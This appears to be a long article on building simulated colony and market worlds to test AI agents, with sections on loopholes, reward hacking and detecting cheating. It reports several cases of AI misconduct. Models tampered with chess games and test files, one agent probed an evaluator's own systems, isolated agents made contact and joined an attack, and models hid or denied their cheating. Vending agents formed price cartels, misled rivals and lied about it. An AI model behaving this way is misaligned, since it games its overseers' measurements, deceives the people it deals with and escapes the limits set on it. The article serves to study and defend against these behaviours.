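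Wang tested the handover rule by switching it off. In this and the other experiments, each setting had 20 runs on an unspecified version of ChatGPT. The model ran at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word and so removes most of the variation between runs. A failure was a machine without a controller, a broken safety rule or a missing document. With handovers on, daily operations took 188 seconds instead of 225, and average failures per run fell from 0.50 to 0.12. In the emergency scenario, average failures fell from 0.70 to 0.25.

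Adding backups would be expected to change failures in this direction, but the failure figures are doubtful. Each run has a whole number of failures, so an average over 20 runs must be a multiple of 0.05. That rules out 0.12, as well as 0.01, the most common value in the paper's main table. Perhaps the number of runs wasn't 20, or the software counted failures in some other way. Until that is clear, small differences in failures between settings should carry little weight.

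Agent Mars can also vary who leads. Under single leadership, the commander always leads. Under functional leadership, the operations director leads daily operations and a geologist or biologist leads scientific work, but the commander still leads emergencies. With strict message routing, functional leadership modestly shortened daily operations, from 232 to 220 seconds, and the scientific expedition, from 61 to 56 seconds. However, it lengthened the disease outbreak from 23 to 28 seconds.

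### Who governs Mars Barn?

Mars Barn has one decision-making role, the governor, which allocates power, schedules repairs and responds to storms. kody-w's *Field Notes from the AI Frontier* describes how about a hundred AI agents on the developer's own social network wrote a "decision engine" for the governor, producing 2,295 lines of code in five competing versions. The simulator then runs that code. As far as the posts show, the language models only write the code, and no model makes decisions inside the base during a run.

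The related game shows how simple such a governor can be. Its sample program checks whether oxygen, water or food will run out within ten days. If so, it gives 70% of the power to producing supplies, 15% to the greenhouse and 15% to heating, and halves the food ration. Otherwise it gives them 40%, 35% and 25%, and provides full rations. A human player handles the exceptions.

The agents on the social network were supposed to give each governor a personality that would determine who survived. One of them found that all five types of governor survived 500 sols from the same seed. An emergency override replaced each governor's own choice with the same safe response, so the governors differed only outside emergencies. Another agent proposed making the override proportional to the severity of the crisis. A study with language models could have the same fault if its scaffold corrected every dangerous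 choice, because all the models would look equally competent.

In the developer's business plan, Wildhaven AI Homes' *Mars Barn* (2026), the governor learns from more than 10,000 simulated runs which decisions lead to survival. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and the posts don't compare a trained governor with an untrained one. The README describes a small language model that retrains every day on the colony's narratives, but it doesn't say that the model has any control over the base.

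The programming itself is an informal experiment in coordination, with mixed results. In another entry of the same series, kody-w's *Field Notes from the AI Frontier* (2026), 99 agents were asked to write a single file connecting the existing modules but produced 134 discussions instead. In *Mars Barn Master Plan, Part Deux* (2026), kody-w argues that if 100 agents can coordinate on a body of code, one AI governor can coordinate a crew of robots. That doesn't follow, because programmers can debate for days and reverse a bad change, while the governor of a base that is losing air can do neither.

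### Messages, votes and translation

The builder also has to decide who can talk to whom. In Agent Mars, the strict rule allows direct messages only along the chain of command. Any other message goes through the operations director or the commander, who forwards it, and the program records both steps. The alternative rule adds a *whitelist* of eleven direct connections between groups, nine of which lead to the AI specialists. Under this rule, a geologist can ask a mapping engineer directly about a rover's route, but a question to a power engineer still has to go through the operations director or the commander.

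With functional leadership, the direct connections cut the scientific expedition's time from 56.0 to 29.8 seconds and its messages from seven to five. The time for daily operations fell from 220.1 to 191.9 seconds. The emergency scenario hardly changed, since most of its messages already go through the commander or the operations director. The dust storm took longer, 50.8 seconds instead of 45.9.

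These savings are uncertain because the handover experiment repeated the strict setting and got different results. The expedition took 34.1 seconds and five messages in that experiment, which would put the whitelist's saving at about four seconds. Daily operations took 188.3 seconds, slightly less than with the direct connections. Wang acknowledges that the times include waiting for the model provider's servers, which may explain some of the difference. But server delays can't explain why the same setting needed seven messages in one experiment and five in the other.

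The program also doesn't model what makes communication on Mars hard, including limited bandwidth, lost messages and the delay to Earth, which Wang puts at 4 to 21 minutes each way. During the spacewalk through a radio shadow, the agents write about a blackout but can still exchange messages as freely as before.

When agents disagree, they can each make a proposal and vote. A proposal needs at least 60% of the votes to win. In the greenhouse scenario, four groups debate how strict a quarantine should be, so a proposal needs three of the four votes. If no proposal wins in two rounds, the leader decides. Voting increased the number of messages in all six scenarios Wang tested, for example from 42 to 48 in daily operations. Reported failures fell from 0.10 to 0.01 in the emergency but rose from 0.05 to 0.30 in daily operations and from 0.01 to 0.20 on the expedition. Wang recommends using votes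 selectively, which is reasonable because of the extra messages alone, but the failure counts are too doubtful to show whether voting reduces failures.

Agent Mars can also give each profession its own technical language and have a translator rewrite messages between them. For example, a geologist's "hydrated silicates" becomes a "volatile signature" for the AI specialists. Translation added one or two messages in most scenarios and lengthened daily operations from 191.9 to 214.6 seconds. Reported failures fell in four scenarios. But one language model plays all the roles and can already use both vocabularies. The misunderstandings the translator is meant to prevent would have to come from the prompts, so this experiment gives little guidance on real teams, whose members have different training.

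### Memory

A simulator has two kinds of memory, the state of the world and the memory of each agent. The state of the world carries physical consequences forward even if no agent remembers their cause. In Mars Barn, for example, kody-w reports that solar panels lose a little capacity every sol and fall to about 70% after 500 sols without repairs. An agent's memory holds only what the scaffold puts back into its prompt.

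Agents in Agent Mars have a short-term memory of the latest turns and a long-term store of summaries. They can also share a pool of memories. In daily operations, this private memory shortened the run from 198 to 165 seconds without changing the number of failures. With the shared pool, the run took 192 seconds, and reported failures fell from 0.20 to 0.05. In the oxygen production scenario, the shared pool lengthened the run from 21.7 to 27.1 seconds. Wang suggests that retrieving irrelevant material slows short tasks.

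These runs are a weak test of memory because they last a few minutes of real time and end with a plan, so no agent has to remember a promise it made months earlier in the mission. Wang proposes scenarios that last many sols (Martian days), but the world would have to change between meetings to give the agents much worth remembering.

### What the Agent Mars score rewards

Wang combines the results of a run in a single number, the Agent Mars Performance Index (AMPI). With the default settings, the formula simplifies to:

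AMPI = 0.4 × 20/(T + 20) + 0.2 × 50/(M + 50) + 0.25 × 3/(F + 3) + 0.15 × 5/(S + 5)

T is the running time in seconds, M the number of messages, F the number of failures and S the number of handovers. Each term shrinks as its quantity grows, so the highest possible score is 1. An optional term for messages that use the whitelist has a default weight of zero. For daily operations with direct connections and functional leadership, the four terms round to 0.04, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.13, and the unrounded terms add up to 0.52. One of the paper's tables gives this total, but three others give 0.54 for the same inputs.

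The index gives 60% of its weight to speed and brevity and doesn't require the team to finish the task, so an idle team can score well. If the agents in daily operations send no messages and stop after one second, without producing any of the four required documents, then T = 1, M = 0, F = 4 and S = 0, and the score is 0.84. That is higher than every score in the paper, including the 0.52 of the team that did the work.

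The score also penalizes safety violations only lightly. The first broken safety rule lowers it by about 0.06, the same amount the expedition gained when its running time fell from 61.2 to 29.8 seconds. Handovers lower the score too, although each one means that the backup system worked.

This last feature distorts one of Wang's comparisons. Voting raised the index only in the emergency scenario, from 0.52 to 0.54. Fewer failures added 0.007 and fewer handovers added 0.010, while the extra time and messages subtracted about 0.004. But the program draws absences at random, so voting has no obvious way to reduce handovers, and more than half of the improvement may be luck.

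Wang also defines a separate measure of task quality, the share of required documents that the team produced minus a penalty λ for each violation. λ is zero by default, so a plan that overrides the safety lock on an airlock can get full marks if it has all its parts. The program looks for required sections or fields, so a bad plan with the right headings also passes. The paper's results tables leave out this measure, so its comparisons give no direct evidence of whether one organisation makes better plans than another.

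### From survival tests to rival colonies

Mars Barn has a more natural score, because a base either survives or it doesn't. But survival is only useful for comparing governors if some bases survive and others fail, and the project has moved from one extreme to the other. In an early version, kody-w reports, the crew starved at around sol 50 in every stress test. The developer then gave the colony 13.4 tonnes of dried food, enough for ten years, and nine automatic responses to emergencies. After that, nobody died in tests of 1,000 sols. The README also reports 100% survival over 17,400 sols of weather based on data from Mars missions.

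The project tests whether a base can survive for 365 sols, but a Martian year has about 668, so a base can pass without going through its worst season. In *Part Deux*, kody-w considers extending the test to a full Martian year, which would be a clear improvement.

Two of the four colonies in the race failed. On developer kody-w's school-style grading scale, they scored 0.0, while the early leader scored 3.3. But kody-w gave the leader both the highest site and the most solar panels, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Testing each site with each panel area would separate the two effects.

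The colonies in the race did not affect each other. The developer planned another module that would make the world competitive, with colonies trading water for solar power, competing for supplies dropped from orbit and sabotaging each other. kody-w's *Field Notes* lists the module as in progress, and on 20 March 2026 the master plan still included multiple colonies among the next modules to build.

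A results page from kody-w's *Mars Barn* (2026), dated 23 March, reports a 365-sol run with three colonies, labelled conservative, balanced and aggressive. All three survived under each of ten seeds. The aggressive colony grew the most, from 60 people to 142, with 105 births, 18 deaths and a net loss of five people to migration. It had about 100 people on average, so if half were women, there were about two births per woman in roughly one Earth year. The colony's high growth comes from this impossible birth rate, so we can't conclude anything from it about aggressive leadership.

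### What physical detail buys and costs

Physical rules give agents outcomes that they can't change by arguing. If the habitat loses pressure at every step, the crew dies unless the agents patch the leak, however well written their plan is. Physical rules also delay the effects of decisions, so a governor who postpones repairs faces the consequences months later. And they give researchers a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agents' writing.

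The drawback of detailed physics is that every physical error becomes an error in the result. When Mars Barn lost 55 kilowatts through its walls, no governor could have saved it, and a researcher who saw only the dead colonies might have blamed the governor. Details that agents can't influence are especially hard to justify. Modeling the habitat's coating doesn't help a governor who can't repaint it, but a wrong value for the coating can determine whether the base survives.

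Text scenarios avoid these errors and take much less work to build. Wang could cover a cyberattack, an epidemic and a landing conflict without modelling computers, germs or spacecraft. Text scenarios suit questions about how a team shares information or settles disagreements. But to compare the quality of plans, a researcher needs a human expert or another language model with knowledge of the subject to judge them, and has to check that the judgments are reliable.

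Many studies need only a moderately detailed simulator. Port of Mars creates a real dilemma with a single number for the settlement's health. A builder simulating a base could start with energy, air, water and heat, and define how each action changes them. A program can track these quantities alongside a text scenario, subtracting the pressure lost each minute while the agents debate. More detail is worth adding when it gives the agents a new choice.

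The number of agents limits the number of runs. Mars Barn's proposed test of 10,000 seeds for 365 sols takes 3.65 million daily decisions, which is practical because the governor is a few hundred lines of ordinary code. A language model governor would need one call per decision, and a roster of 93 agents that each acted once a sol would need about 339 million calls. With 20 seeds, a single language model governor needs 7,300 calls. A builder can use the coded governor to find out whether the world is too easy or too hard, and then run the language model in a world where decisions matter.

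## Finding and closing the simulator's loopholes

A coded governor can show whether a world is too easy or too hard, but it seldom reveals how an agent could cheat, because it does only what its programmer thought of. An *exploit* is a way to score or survive by using a flaw in the simulator or its scoring instead of the skill the researchers want to test. Language models try many things no programmer thought of, so a builder should expect them to find exploits.

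Reinforcement learning can push agents toward loopholes because the program calculates the reward without reference to what the designer intended. Suppose playing as intended never earns more than 100 points, but one in every thousand sequences of actions triggers a bug worth 1,000. An agent that tries sequences at random has a 1% chance of hitting the bug in ten tries, and will almost certainly hit it within 10,000. Once it does, training favours the bug over any intended strategy.

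Most language model agents don't train inside the simulator, but they can learn to exploit loopholes in earlier training or during a run. CAISI's *Background*, a 2025 text from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, raises the possibility that models learned such tricks while training on coding tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which feedback led models to game their reward without further training. Long simulations supply plenty of feedback, since the agent sees after each step how its last action changed its balance or its oxygen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly says that an agent's actions change what it observes next, which gives it repeated chances to use a small flaw.

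Researchers can unknowingly add to the pressure to exploit bugs. If a team tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt may have done so well because it led the agent to a bug.

### Four kinds of exploit

It helps to sort exploits by the part of the study that has to change.

| Kind | Example in a colony world | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the simulated physics | A rover drives through a wall and saves the oxygen that the airlock would use | Correct the rule that updates the world |
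| Gap between score and goal | A colony that earns points for repairs breaks its own pumps and mends them | Change the score |
| Tampering with the program or its records | An agent edits the file that stores its oxygen level | Keep the agent away from the files |
| Reaching outside the test | An agent finds the storm schedule in the project's public code | Restrict the network |

"Physics" here includes the rules for money and trade, because a bug in the market can create wealth just as a bug in the airlock can create air. Reading records that the designer meant to hide, without altering them, is similar to tampering but milder.

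Other classifications are coarser. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates agents that game the reward from agents that break constraints the designers believed were firm. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings on cheating in November 2025, distinguish *solution contamination*, where an agent obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Grader gaming includes both exploiting a badly chosen score and disabling a check. A builder has to distinguish the two, because a better score won't protect a file that the agent can edit.

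### Exploits and ruthless strategies

As a rough test, a move is a strategy rather than the use of a flaw if it would still work after the programmer corrected every unrealistic detail in the simulator. A colony that buys every water filter on the market and resells them at triple the price is behaving ruthlessly, but the move would work on a real Mars for the same reason it works in the simulator. The price-fixing seen in Vending-Bench Arena would also work in the real world.

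Evaluators define cheating differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, counts actions outside the task's scope or against its stated rules. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, counts the use of bugs as well as forbidden strategies. CAISI has the broadest definition, under which any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent is cheating for the purpose of measurement, even if it broke no rule and the model had no way of knowing. This is the most useful standard for a simulated world, where nobody can write a rule against every bug. But it works only if the designer has written down the intent before the runs, because otherwise it is tempting to call any embarrassing victory an exploit.

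Suppose one colony posts thousands of empty trade offers on the shared message board. The scaffold shows each agent only the latest 50 messages, so the other colonies miss a storm warning and lose their crops. This case is hard to judge. No rule forbids the offers, and jamming a rival's communications is possible in real life, but a human crew would soon filter out the junk, and the attack succeeds only because of the 50-message limit.

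The designer can move storm warnings to a separate channel and run the world again. If the colony's lead disappears, the lead came from the scaffold, and the harvest figures don't measure who farms better. The attempt is still evidence about the agent, at least if its messages show that it meant to bury the warning. In cases like this, it is best to record the attempt and the result separately.

Loopholes in written rules are also difficult because real institutions have them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trains models in simulated institutions where a plan can obey all the current rules and still use them in a way nobody intended. When a plan succeeds, the program adds a rule that blocks it, and the model has to look for another gap. Such plans are the subject of a study of lawmaking, but they would spoil a test of how well agents run a water supply.

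The study identifies loopholes by checking whether the model rediscovers ones the researchers had hidden, either historical cases or ones they planted, rather than by relying on high scores. This method can confirm known loopholes, but it can't determine whether something new the model finds is also a loophole.

### From boats to hide-and-seek

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. The physics worked as intended, so the fault was entirely in rewarding points instead of winning.

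*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) showed how common such surprises were in programs that evolve solutions by mutation and selection. Researchers who selected simulated creatures for speed got tall ones that moved quickly at the start by falling over. In a program-repair experiment, the evolved program deleted the file of correct answers, after which an empty output passed the test. Some digital organisms stopped reproducing when the researcher measured them and resumed afterwards, an early parallel to what researchers now call evaluation awareness. Selection produced all these behaviors without any understanding on the organisms' part.

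OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment of 2019 added competition. Teams of hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps away. Later the seekers discovered that an agent standing on a box could hold it and move, so they rode boxes up to the shelters and jumped in. The designers hadn't planned for this, and no real person could do it. The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could use one. An exploit by one side in a competitive world can therefore change what everyone else learns, and the later behaviour is hard to understand without knowing about the flaw.

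Dharna and colleagues wrote their collection of 26 cases as a sequel to the 2018 catalogue. Sixteen of the cases are new accounts from the scientists involved. They conclude that models trained on internet-scale data have not removed the old problems and can make them worse. However, a collection of anecdotes can't show how often exploits occur, because it leaves out agents that behaved as expected.

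### Language models that alter the test

Measuring how often models exploit loopholes requires controlled tests. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. In about 37% of its games, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it acts, tried to alter the game instead of outplaying the engine. It won this way in only about 6% of its games. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, tried to alter the game in somewhat more than 10% of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

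The study's design matters more than its rates, which are out of date because all four models are old by now. The models were told to win against an engine far too strong for any of them, so the study measured what they do when honest play is hopeless. It didn't test whether they would have tampered against an opponent they could beat.

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, looked for cheating in records of tests it had run for other purposes. Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. According to Hamin and Edelman, it occurred in 0.3% of the records on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose solutions some models found online. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, 0.1% of records contained a solution taken from a newer version of the code, and 0.2% contained one that passed the checks without a proper repair. The figure was 4.8% on an internal version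 of CVE-Bench. Models there had to cause some effect on a server through a particular security hole, but sometimes they just overloaded the server. All four figures are lower bounds.

CAISI found that a few CVE-Bench tasks had specific loopholes that several models used independently, which partly explains the benchmark's high figure. Models tried shortcuts much more often than the shortcuts worked. All the models reviewed tried to guess the secret answer on at least one Cybench puzzle, and every guess was wrong. Several edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't help, because the scoring system restores those files before it grades the work.

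AISI directly measured attempts to cheat in simulated hacking tasks with a defined scope. Every model it analyzed tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them. But a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, which CAISI cites, found that more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible versions of common tests. Both results can be right, because even a capable model can pass an impossible test only by cheating.

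In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task unsolvable, and the model tried so persistently to reach the institute's own systems that it triggered a security alert, but it did not get in. According to METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test made contact with one another in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

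### Exploits in worlds with many agents

Multi-agent worlds have the same four kinds of exploit, but in them a flaw can spread and the usual measures of group health can fail at the same time. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs that controlled ten players at once in two small games. In one, Cleanup, players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river. Each program received the live data structure holding the world's state.

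Gallego found no evidence of exploits in the ordinary experiments, but each setting had only three independent runs, so a rare exploit could easily have failed to appear. He then prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system. It found five attacks that changed the world's data directly and multiplied the reward by up to 59. The measures of social health also improved.

The improvement is less strange than it sounds. Gallego's measures include these three:

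- efficiency, the total reward of all players per step
- equality, which falls as the gaps between players' rewards grow
- sustainability, the average time at which players collect reward

All three measures depend on the rewards, so false rewards spread evenly across players and throughout the run make a society look rich, equal and sustainable. Adding more measures doesn't help if they are all calculated from the same corrupted record. A builder needs at least one check on the state of the simulated world itself, such as whether players ate more apples than grew.

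*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* examines how exploits spread between agents that write code together. In its experiments, agents submitted programs that contained an exploit, but their written reasoning left it out or described it as legitimate, or even as a precaution. The model could recognise the same mechanisms as exploits but excused them when it judged its own work.

If eight colonies on a shared message board all use the same bug, they may not have discovered it independently, so reporting that "80% of agents cheated" would overstate the evidence. Researchers can check the message log to see who found the bug and who copied it.

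### An illustration: the oxygen transfer

Suppose two simulated colonies can send each other oxygen. The sender has 20 units and the recipient has 10. The program subtracts the transfer amount from the sender's stock, adds it to the recipient's, and resets any negative stock to zero. If the sender enters a transfer of −30, its stock rises to 50, while the recipient's falls to −20 and is reset to zero. The colonies now have 50 units between them instead of 30.

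| Stage | Sender | Recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| After the subtraction and addition | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| After the reset | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Subtracting −30 adds 30, so the sender now has 50 units. The recipient has lost its whole supply, and the combined total has increased by 20 units.

A *conservation check* compares the oxygen in the world with what the accounts allow. If Oₜ is the total at the start of step t, and the colonies produce Pₜ, breathe Cₜ and leak Lₜ during the step, the discrepancy is

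rₜ = Oₜ₊₁ − (Oₜ + Pₜ − Cₜ − Lₜ)

In a correct program, rₜ is zero apart from rounding errors. Here nothing was produced, breathed or leaked, so r = 50 − 30 = 20. The program should therefore stop the run and save the step for inspection.

The table also shows that the conservation check has to compare complete steps, using the values that the next step will start from. In the middle row the total is still 30, so a check between the arithmetic and the reset would miss the error. A check for negative stocks after the reset would miss it too, since 50 and 0 are both allowed.

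The check should also run at every step. A check at the end of a 365-day run can show that oxygen is missing or surplus, but not when the error began. It can also miss errors that cancel out. For example, the transfer might create 20 units and, a week later, a faulty tank might lose 20.

A conservation check alone won't close this loophole. With a transfer of −10, the sender's stock rises from 20 to 30, the recipient's falls from 10 to 0, and the total stays at 30. The check passes even though one colony has taken all of the other's stock. The program also needs a rule that rejects any transfer amount that is negative or larger than the sender's stock. This repair is the same whether the agent typed the minus sign by mistake or on purpose, but intent matters a great deal in judging whether the agent stole.

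### Six checks, in order

The sequence below starts with checks that cost almost nothing and ends with the ones that need expensive runs and human time.

The first step is to run baseline agents, which are simple scripted agents that do nothing, act at random or follow a few fixed rules. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, a summary of a checklist from researchers at Berkeley, gives the standard for ordinary benchmarks: an agent that does nothing should score zero and a random one about zero, and anything more indicates a bug. The Agent Mars index would have failed this test, because an idle team could outscore the team that did the work. A simulated world often needs a different threshold, because an idle business keeps its starting money and an idle base may survive on its stores for months. In that case, only what an agent achieves beyond the idle agent's result should count. Random agents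 are also useful because they tend to enter negative numbers and leave fields empty, which programmers may have forgotten to handle.

The next kind of check is the *invariant*, a statement that must hold at every step. For example, oxygen is conserved, money enters the market only through listed sources, dead settlers take no actions, and this month's population equals last month's plus births and arrivals minus deaths and departures. Invariants like these catch accounting errors but not absurd values that add up correctly. The aggressive Mars Barn colony from the previous section has an impossible birth rate, yet it passes the population test exactly (60 + 105 − 18 − 5 = 142), so a builder should also set limits on rates.

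The third check is whether the scoring is isolated from the agents. A separate program that the agents can neither read nor change should compute the score from the stored state of the world, not from what agents report about themselves. In Gallego's games, giving each program a copy of the data instead of the original would have blocked direct changes to the world. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends using scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about and removing files that give away the solution. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. Its hacking tests still need some internet access, so CAISI allows software installation and a list of approved sites.

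A simulator can leak answers through details that are easy to overlook, such as an experiment's name. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, an agent running on DeepSeek's V4 Pro often examined the simulator's interface instead of experimenting on the world. In one session, it learned from the experiment's name that conditions would shift between two stages, a trap it was supposed to discover from data. The researchers measured the problem by counting final reports that repeated the name, then hid the name and removed the administrative parts of the interface from the agent's network. The builder of a simulated colony could plant such a name to detect agents that inspect the simulator.

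The next step is to make sure that the task is solvable. The chess study and AISI's faulty test both show what can happen when no honest route exists. In a colony simulation, at least one scripted agent, perhaps with full knowledge of coming storms, should survive from every starting seed. A seed that nothing can survive should be dropped or kept as a separate test of behaviour under hopeless conditions. It also helps to include an action for reporting that the goal is out of reach, so that an honest agent has something to do.

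After the real runs, people should read the highest-scoring ones in full, since successful exploits tend to be there, and a random sample of the rest to look for failed attempts, which don't raise the score. Software can help with long logs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several language models read each record, along with a list of known tricks, the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. People confirmed every successful case that it published. CAISI recommends starting with models that flag too much and refining their instructions later.

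Reviewers should rely on the agents' actions more than on their explanations. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and called it wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Reviewers can miss exploits too, so it is worth testing them on records that contain known ones.

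The last check is to replay suspicious runs under altered rules. Feeding the recorded actions back into a corrected simulator shows how much of the score depended on the flaw. In the oxygen example, the sender would be left with 20 units instead of 50. Letting the agent play again in the corrected world shows whether it can do well without the flaw, which may have been only the easiest of several good routes. CAISI mentions a real case of this kind, in which the company Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosted many test answers and the models' performance fell by about 15%. A large drop doesn't prove cheating, because the change may also have removed something useful. Rerunning the baseline agents shows whether the world has become harder for everyone.

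### How to report affected runs

Even a careful team will find some exploits after the runs are over, and how it treats them can decide the result. In June 2026, for example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

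| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures is its standard method, but this treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have completed honestly. Counting them as successes measures the ability to obtain a pass by any means. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that carried the most information, which is why that interval is so wide.

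Suppose an agent plays 20 runs, with ten honest successes, four honest failures and six exploits. Its success rate is 50% if exploits count as failures, 71% if they are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. A report should give all three rates, along with the number of affected runs for each model and the method used to find them. The team should decide how to treat exploits in the main figure before it sees the results. CAISI suggests discarding affected runs when cheating is rare and building automatic failure into the scoring when it is common. Counting exploits as successes is unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

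In a shared world, unlike in METR's separate tasks, an exploit also damages the results of other agents. If the team fails the colony that entered −30 but keeps its neighbour's score, the neighbour still appears to have run out of air through bad planning. The exploit affects the whole run from that step on, so step-by-step checks are useful because they let the team keep everything up to the first exploit. After fixing the loophole, the team should run all the models again on the new version and should not rank results from the two versions together.

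### Are exploits findings in themselves?

Some researchers would object to treating exploits as contamination. The hide-and-seek agents are famous largely for learning to ride boxes, which nobody had planned. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both exploits and discoveries, such as Go moves that no human had considered, and that people should filter surprising results rather than suppress them. For safety research, an agent that tampers with its records may be more important than any harvest figure, so a team that quietly deletes such runs could lose its most useful evidence.

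That argument is right about keeping the runs, but it doesn't establish what they show. An exploit always shows that the simulator has a flaw. It shows something about the agent's tendencies only if, as in any test of propensity, an honest route was open, and if the agent had enough information to recognise the move as out of bounds. AISI's tasks, which state their scope and rules, usually come close to meeting these conditions, but a colony doesn't meet them if it discovers by accident that an amount of −30 works in a world with no rule about negative amounts.

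Exploit rates need even more care because they describe a model in a particular world. The CVE-Bench figures depended on which tasks happened to have loopholes, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. A low rate isn't always good news, since METR warns that if later models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model has stopped cheating or is hiding it, researchers need flaws whose location they already know, which is a good reason to plant a few in a separate version of the world and watch which agents use them.

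## Running competitive worlds

In a world with rivals, the other agents are part of the test. When one agent finds a cheaper supplier or a better argument, its opponents have to respond, so the task gets harder as models improve.

Scores in competitive worlds are only relative. If seven agents compete for one prize, their average chance of winning is one in seven, however skilled they are. If every model improved by the same amount, no win rate would change. To measure whether agents are getting better at running a business, researchers need a fixed point of comparison. They can run each model alone in the same world or put the same baseline agent into every contest.

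Rivalry also gives agents a reason to mistreat each other, so researchers have to separate strategic mistakes from misconduct. A strategic mistake, such as paying a supplier that has gone bankrupt, lowers the agent's own score, while misconduct deceives or harms someone and may well raise the score.

### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Vending-Bench Arena is the multiplayer version of Vending-Bench 2. Its developer, Andon Labs, has also let agents run real vending machines. In the single-player version, an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders and stocks goods, sets prices and answers complaints. It also has to pay daily fees and deal with demands for refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent's score is the money in its account at the end of the year.

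The Arena puts several of these machines at the same location. In the July 2026 round, the location was a busy tourist street in San Francisco, according to Inc. Russia. The agents could email each other under human names. They knew they were writing to other AI systems, but not which models. They could also trade, and some sold stock to competitors.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agents were told to make more money than the other models, a relative goal like the one in the winner-take-all version of the algae tank. The agents could report each other to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply and management never intervened. The Arena therefore tests what agents do when nobody enforces the rules, and its results might differ if management occasionally imposed a fine.

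The table compares what five models earned alone and against rivals. The single-player balances and the September results come from Andon Labs. The July Arena balances are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

| Model | Arena round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
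| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All five models earned less with competitors nearby, and their ranking changed. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but finished slightly behind it in the Arena, and Grok 4.7 lost its lead over Opus 5.5.

Balances from different Arena rounds are not comparable because the competitors differ. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 when each ran alone, but about $1,100 more in the Arena. Opus 5 had faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which ended with about $3,200, while Opus 5.5 faced GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5's higher Arena balance may reflect the other agents' prices more than any improvement in the Claude model.

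Press reports often miss this distinction. TechRepublic presents the $11,182 as the result of a year-long competition, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists it as a single-player average. The balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best-known figure from early 2026, is also an average of five runs without rivals. It includes the starting $500, so not all of it is profit.

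### Cartels, false quotes and refunds

The Arena first attracted wide attention in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. It recruited all three competitors, according to Claude World, a site that summarised Andon Labs' post. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to rivals that had run short.

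In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel. According to Inc. Russia, Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle to buy, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

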